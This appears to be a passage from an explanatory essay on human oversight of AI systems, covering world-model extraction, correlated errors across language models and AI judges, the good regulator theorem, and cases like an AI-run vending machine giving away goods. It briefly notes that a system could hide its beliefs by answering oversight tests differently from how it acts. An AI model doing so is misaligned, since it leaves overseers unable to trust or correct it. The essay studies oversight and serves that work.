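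Researchers have done this only on a very small scale. The environments in the 2025 experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, and Richens and colleagues leave methods for larger ones to future work. A society described by thirty yes-or-no facts would have about a billion states. With five actions, that makes nearly 6 × 10¹⁸ transition probabilities, far too many to extract one by one or to read. A practical method would have to extract a simplified model and choose well what to leave out.

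The extracted probabilities are also accurate only if the agent is competent at the goals used to reveal them. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that drops this requirement and instead assumes that the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. An overseer might find this model more useful, because a false belief about how voters will react to a tax could explain a bad recommendation before anyone acted on it. But a system could hide its beliefs by answering the test questions differently from how it would act, which would break the assumption.

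Interpretability researchers look for models inside neural networks instead. Richens and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 suggesting that some agents trained without an explicit model still plan ahead. But most models researchers find this way, like the Othello network's representation of the board, describe only the present state and not what each action would lead to. A probe, a small program trained to read a network's activity, may also need retraining whenever the network or its surroundings change. If researchers decide in advance what the probe should look for, it can be unclear whether the model was in the network or in the probe.

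People would find a model easier to use if it were in words. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested whether a language model could describe an environment from only a record of actions and observations. The researchers used seven toy environments, including small grid worlds and an easy version of Minesweeper, and removed the names, descriptions and rewards. In a block-stacking task, the language model correctly identified that some of the numbers described a stack and another described the item being held. In the grid worlds, it often misidentified the marker for the agent's own position as a fixed object, a door or the goal.

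That experiment recovered a description of an environment from data, which is easier than recovering what another AI system believes about a society. The error is also a problem for steering, because a description that treats the one thing the agent controls as part of the background might still predict what usually happens but would be a poor guide to what to do. Zhu makes the related point that language models can learn to produce plausible sequences of events without learning accurately what each action causes. A model recovered from such a system might therefore be less useful than the system's fluent predictions suggest.

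Developers could make recovery unnecessary by keeping the model separate from the start. Zhu describes several systems for using the web, such as WebDreamer, in which one component simulates the results of possible actions to help the agent plan. Officials could put their own "what if" questions to such a simulator, and so use the model without understanding how it worked, much as drivers use satellite navigation. But they would still need a way to tell when its answers were wrong, and they would have to make sure the AI system based its decisions on the same simulator.

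### Checking one AI system against another

A patient who cannot judge a diagnosis can get a second opinion. Similarly, people could ask several AI systems the same question and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one system is wrong. This works less well if the systems make the same mistakes, because they may then agree on a wrong answer.

Suppose two systems each give wrong answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions with four options. If their errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, they give the same wrong answer to only 1.3 per cent of the questions, so comparing their answers misses about 7 per cent of the first system's errors. Now suppose that when one system is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same option 60 per cent of the time. The comparison then misses 30 per cent of the first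 system's errors, which makes it a much weaker check, though still worth making.

The 60 per cent figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that switching to better systems will not by itself make the checks more independent.

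Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. If each forecaster's errors have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging N forecasts multiplies the variance by

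ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 therefore removes only 15 per cent of the variance, compared with 53 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

Spiro's figure probably overstates the problem. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two forecasters who answer 50 per cent to every question have perfectly correlated errors whatever their methods. Part of the 0.77 therefore comes from the questions rather than the models, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figures come from similar questions. The models are also several generations old.

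*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It measured how far ten models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Within one group of models, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90. But those of Claude and Gemini, the two that deviated least, had a correlation of just 0.12 with each other and below 0.20 with the group. Spiro had found a correlation of 0.74 between earlier versions of Claude and Gemini on forecasts. How independent two systems are may therefore depend on their versions and the type of task, so an overseer would have to measure it on the questions that matter.

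Taking a vote is a poor way to use several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors (those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average) and partly because it counted weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, which the paper treats as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But a user would still have to know which model to believe, and if a question has four options, at least one of 15 random guesses will be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

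Asking another AI system to settle the matter raises the same problem again. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. An older system that people have learned to trust may therefore be a poor judge of a newer and better one.

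Shared errors can also harm people when nobody is comparing the systems. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of twenty firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of this difference is reasonable, since any competent employer would turn down an unqualified applicant. But when the models make the same mistake about an applicant, that person cannot avoid it by applying elsewhere.

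Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for businesses' access to language models in late 2025. They suggest encouraging competition and giving AI companies more duties as society depends more on them, as regulators already do with the largest banks. Banks whose failure would cause more damage must hold more capital, and regulators keep an even stricter category empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. More companies would help when one company's system breaks down, but would do less about shared mistakes, since Kim and colleagues found these across companies as well.

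Human experts could provide a more independent check if institutions kept them, but even they may share some of the models' biases. Spiro found that people's forecasts before ChatGPT tended to go wrong in the same subject areas as the models' later forecasts, though the comparison covered only five areas. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had since influenced forecasters on Metaculus, but the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

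### What an overseer has to model

All of these methods make people overseers of AI systems, and an overseer who can still change what happens is also a regulator. According to Janssen, Aguirre has made a related argument about overseers and models at the scale of a civilization. The outcome an overseer is supposed to regulate determines whether the good regulator theorem implies that the overseer must have a model of the AI system, of the society, or of both.

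As Kumar and colleagues read the theorem, an AI judge only has to distinguish between situations that call for different verdicts. To check answers against a source document, it needs to know the document but not how the system it is judging works. In their experiments, the judge found 98 per cent as many errors with the most relevant 11 per cent of the document as it did with the full text.

Suppose an AI system recommends raising or cutting interest rates, and a central bank's governors can approve or reject its advice. The governors need to know about both the AI system and the economy.

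| | Economy overheating | Economy in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends a rise | approve | reject |
| System recommends a cut | reject | approve |

If the four cases are equally likely, the recommendation alone carries 0 bits of information about the right response, as does the state of the economy alone, but together they carry the full 1 bit. The governors don't need to know why the system made its recommendation, as long as they have their own evidence about the economy.

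Suppose the system is always right, so that only the two "approve" cases occur. Governors who approve everything without reading it are then optimal regulators. By Conant and Ashby's definition, they are also a model of what they regulate, like the hunter with the better gun who fires the same shot every time. The 1970 theorem therefore gives no way to distinguish competent oversight of a reliable system from no oversight at all, because the two differ in their results only when the system makes a mistake.

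A scandal in South Korea shows why overseers may need to know about society. As Chin and colleagues recount, Starbucks Korea held a "Tank Day" promotion for a drinks tumbler in May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. The slogan, which an AI tool had reportedly helped to write, seemed to many Koreans to mock the country's pro-democracy movement, and the company's chief executive lost the job. The promotion had passed through four stages of approval involving seven people. Some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and none raised the history. The slogan was reportedly added later, without approval, but the name and date should have been enough to warn the reviewers, and knowing how the AI tool chose its rhymes would not have helped them.

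The more general theorem by Virgo and colleagues covers overseers who act repeatedly and deal with the results of their earlier actions. Suppose an AI system runs a benefits office, and up to 8,000 complaints a month is acceptable. While the system runs, its rules become outdated and the monthly number of complaints rises by 1,000 each month. While it is suspended, staff update the rules and the number falls at the same rate. A regulator suspends the system when monthly complaints reach 6,000 and restarts it when they fall to 2,000.

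This regulator works like the thermostat. An observer can attribute to it the belief that there are between 2,000 and 5,000 complaints a month while the AI system is running, and between 3,000 and 6,000 while it is suspended. These beliefs are about the complaints that the system and society produce together. In the theorem, the environment is everything outside the regulator, so a good regulator does not need beliefs about whether complaints rose because the system changed or because the public did.

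The regulator can remain this ignorant only while complaints change slowly. If a new version of the system adds 7,000 complaints in a month, they go from 2,000 to 9,000 before the regulator can respond. The regulator then fails from every starting point, and the theorem no longer guarantees it a correct model. It would need information that arrives before the complaints do. If the jumps came from new versions of the system, this information could be the results of tests on those versions, and the regulator would need to know something about the AI system. If the jumps came from sudden changes in what people were claiming, the regulator would need to know about the society.

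An overseer that is good enough in one place may therefore fail in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine in the company's offices and lost money. A later version did much better there, with improved models and oversight tools that included a second AI agent acting as chief executive. But when the same AI system, with the same overseer, served different customers at *The Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

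Gardhouse and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act handles such agents badly, because it was written on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once in use. They add that occasional monitoring leaves regulators without the tools to oversee agents and step in when necessary. Such monitoring has the same problem as the late report. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

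More logging alone would not solve this. Janssen points out that an ordinary log records what an AI agent did and when, but not whether a person could have stopped it. To establish that, the log must also show that someone had the authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to do so.
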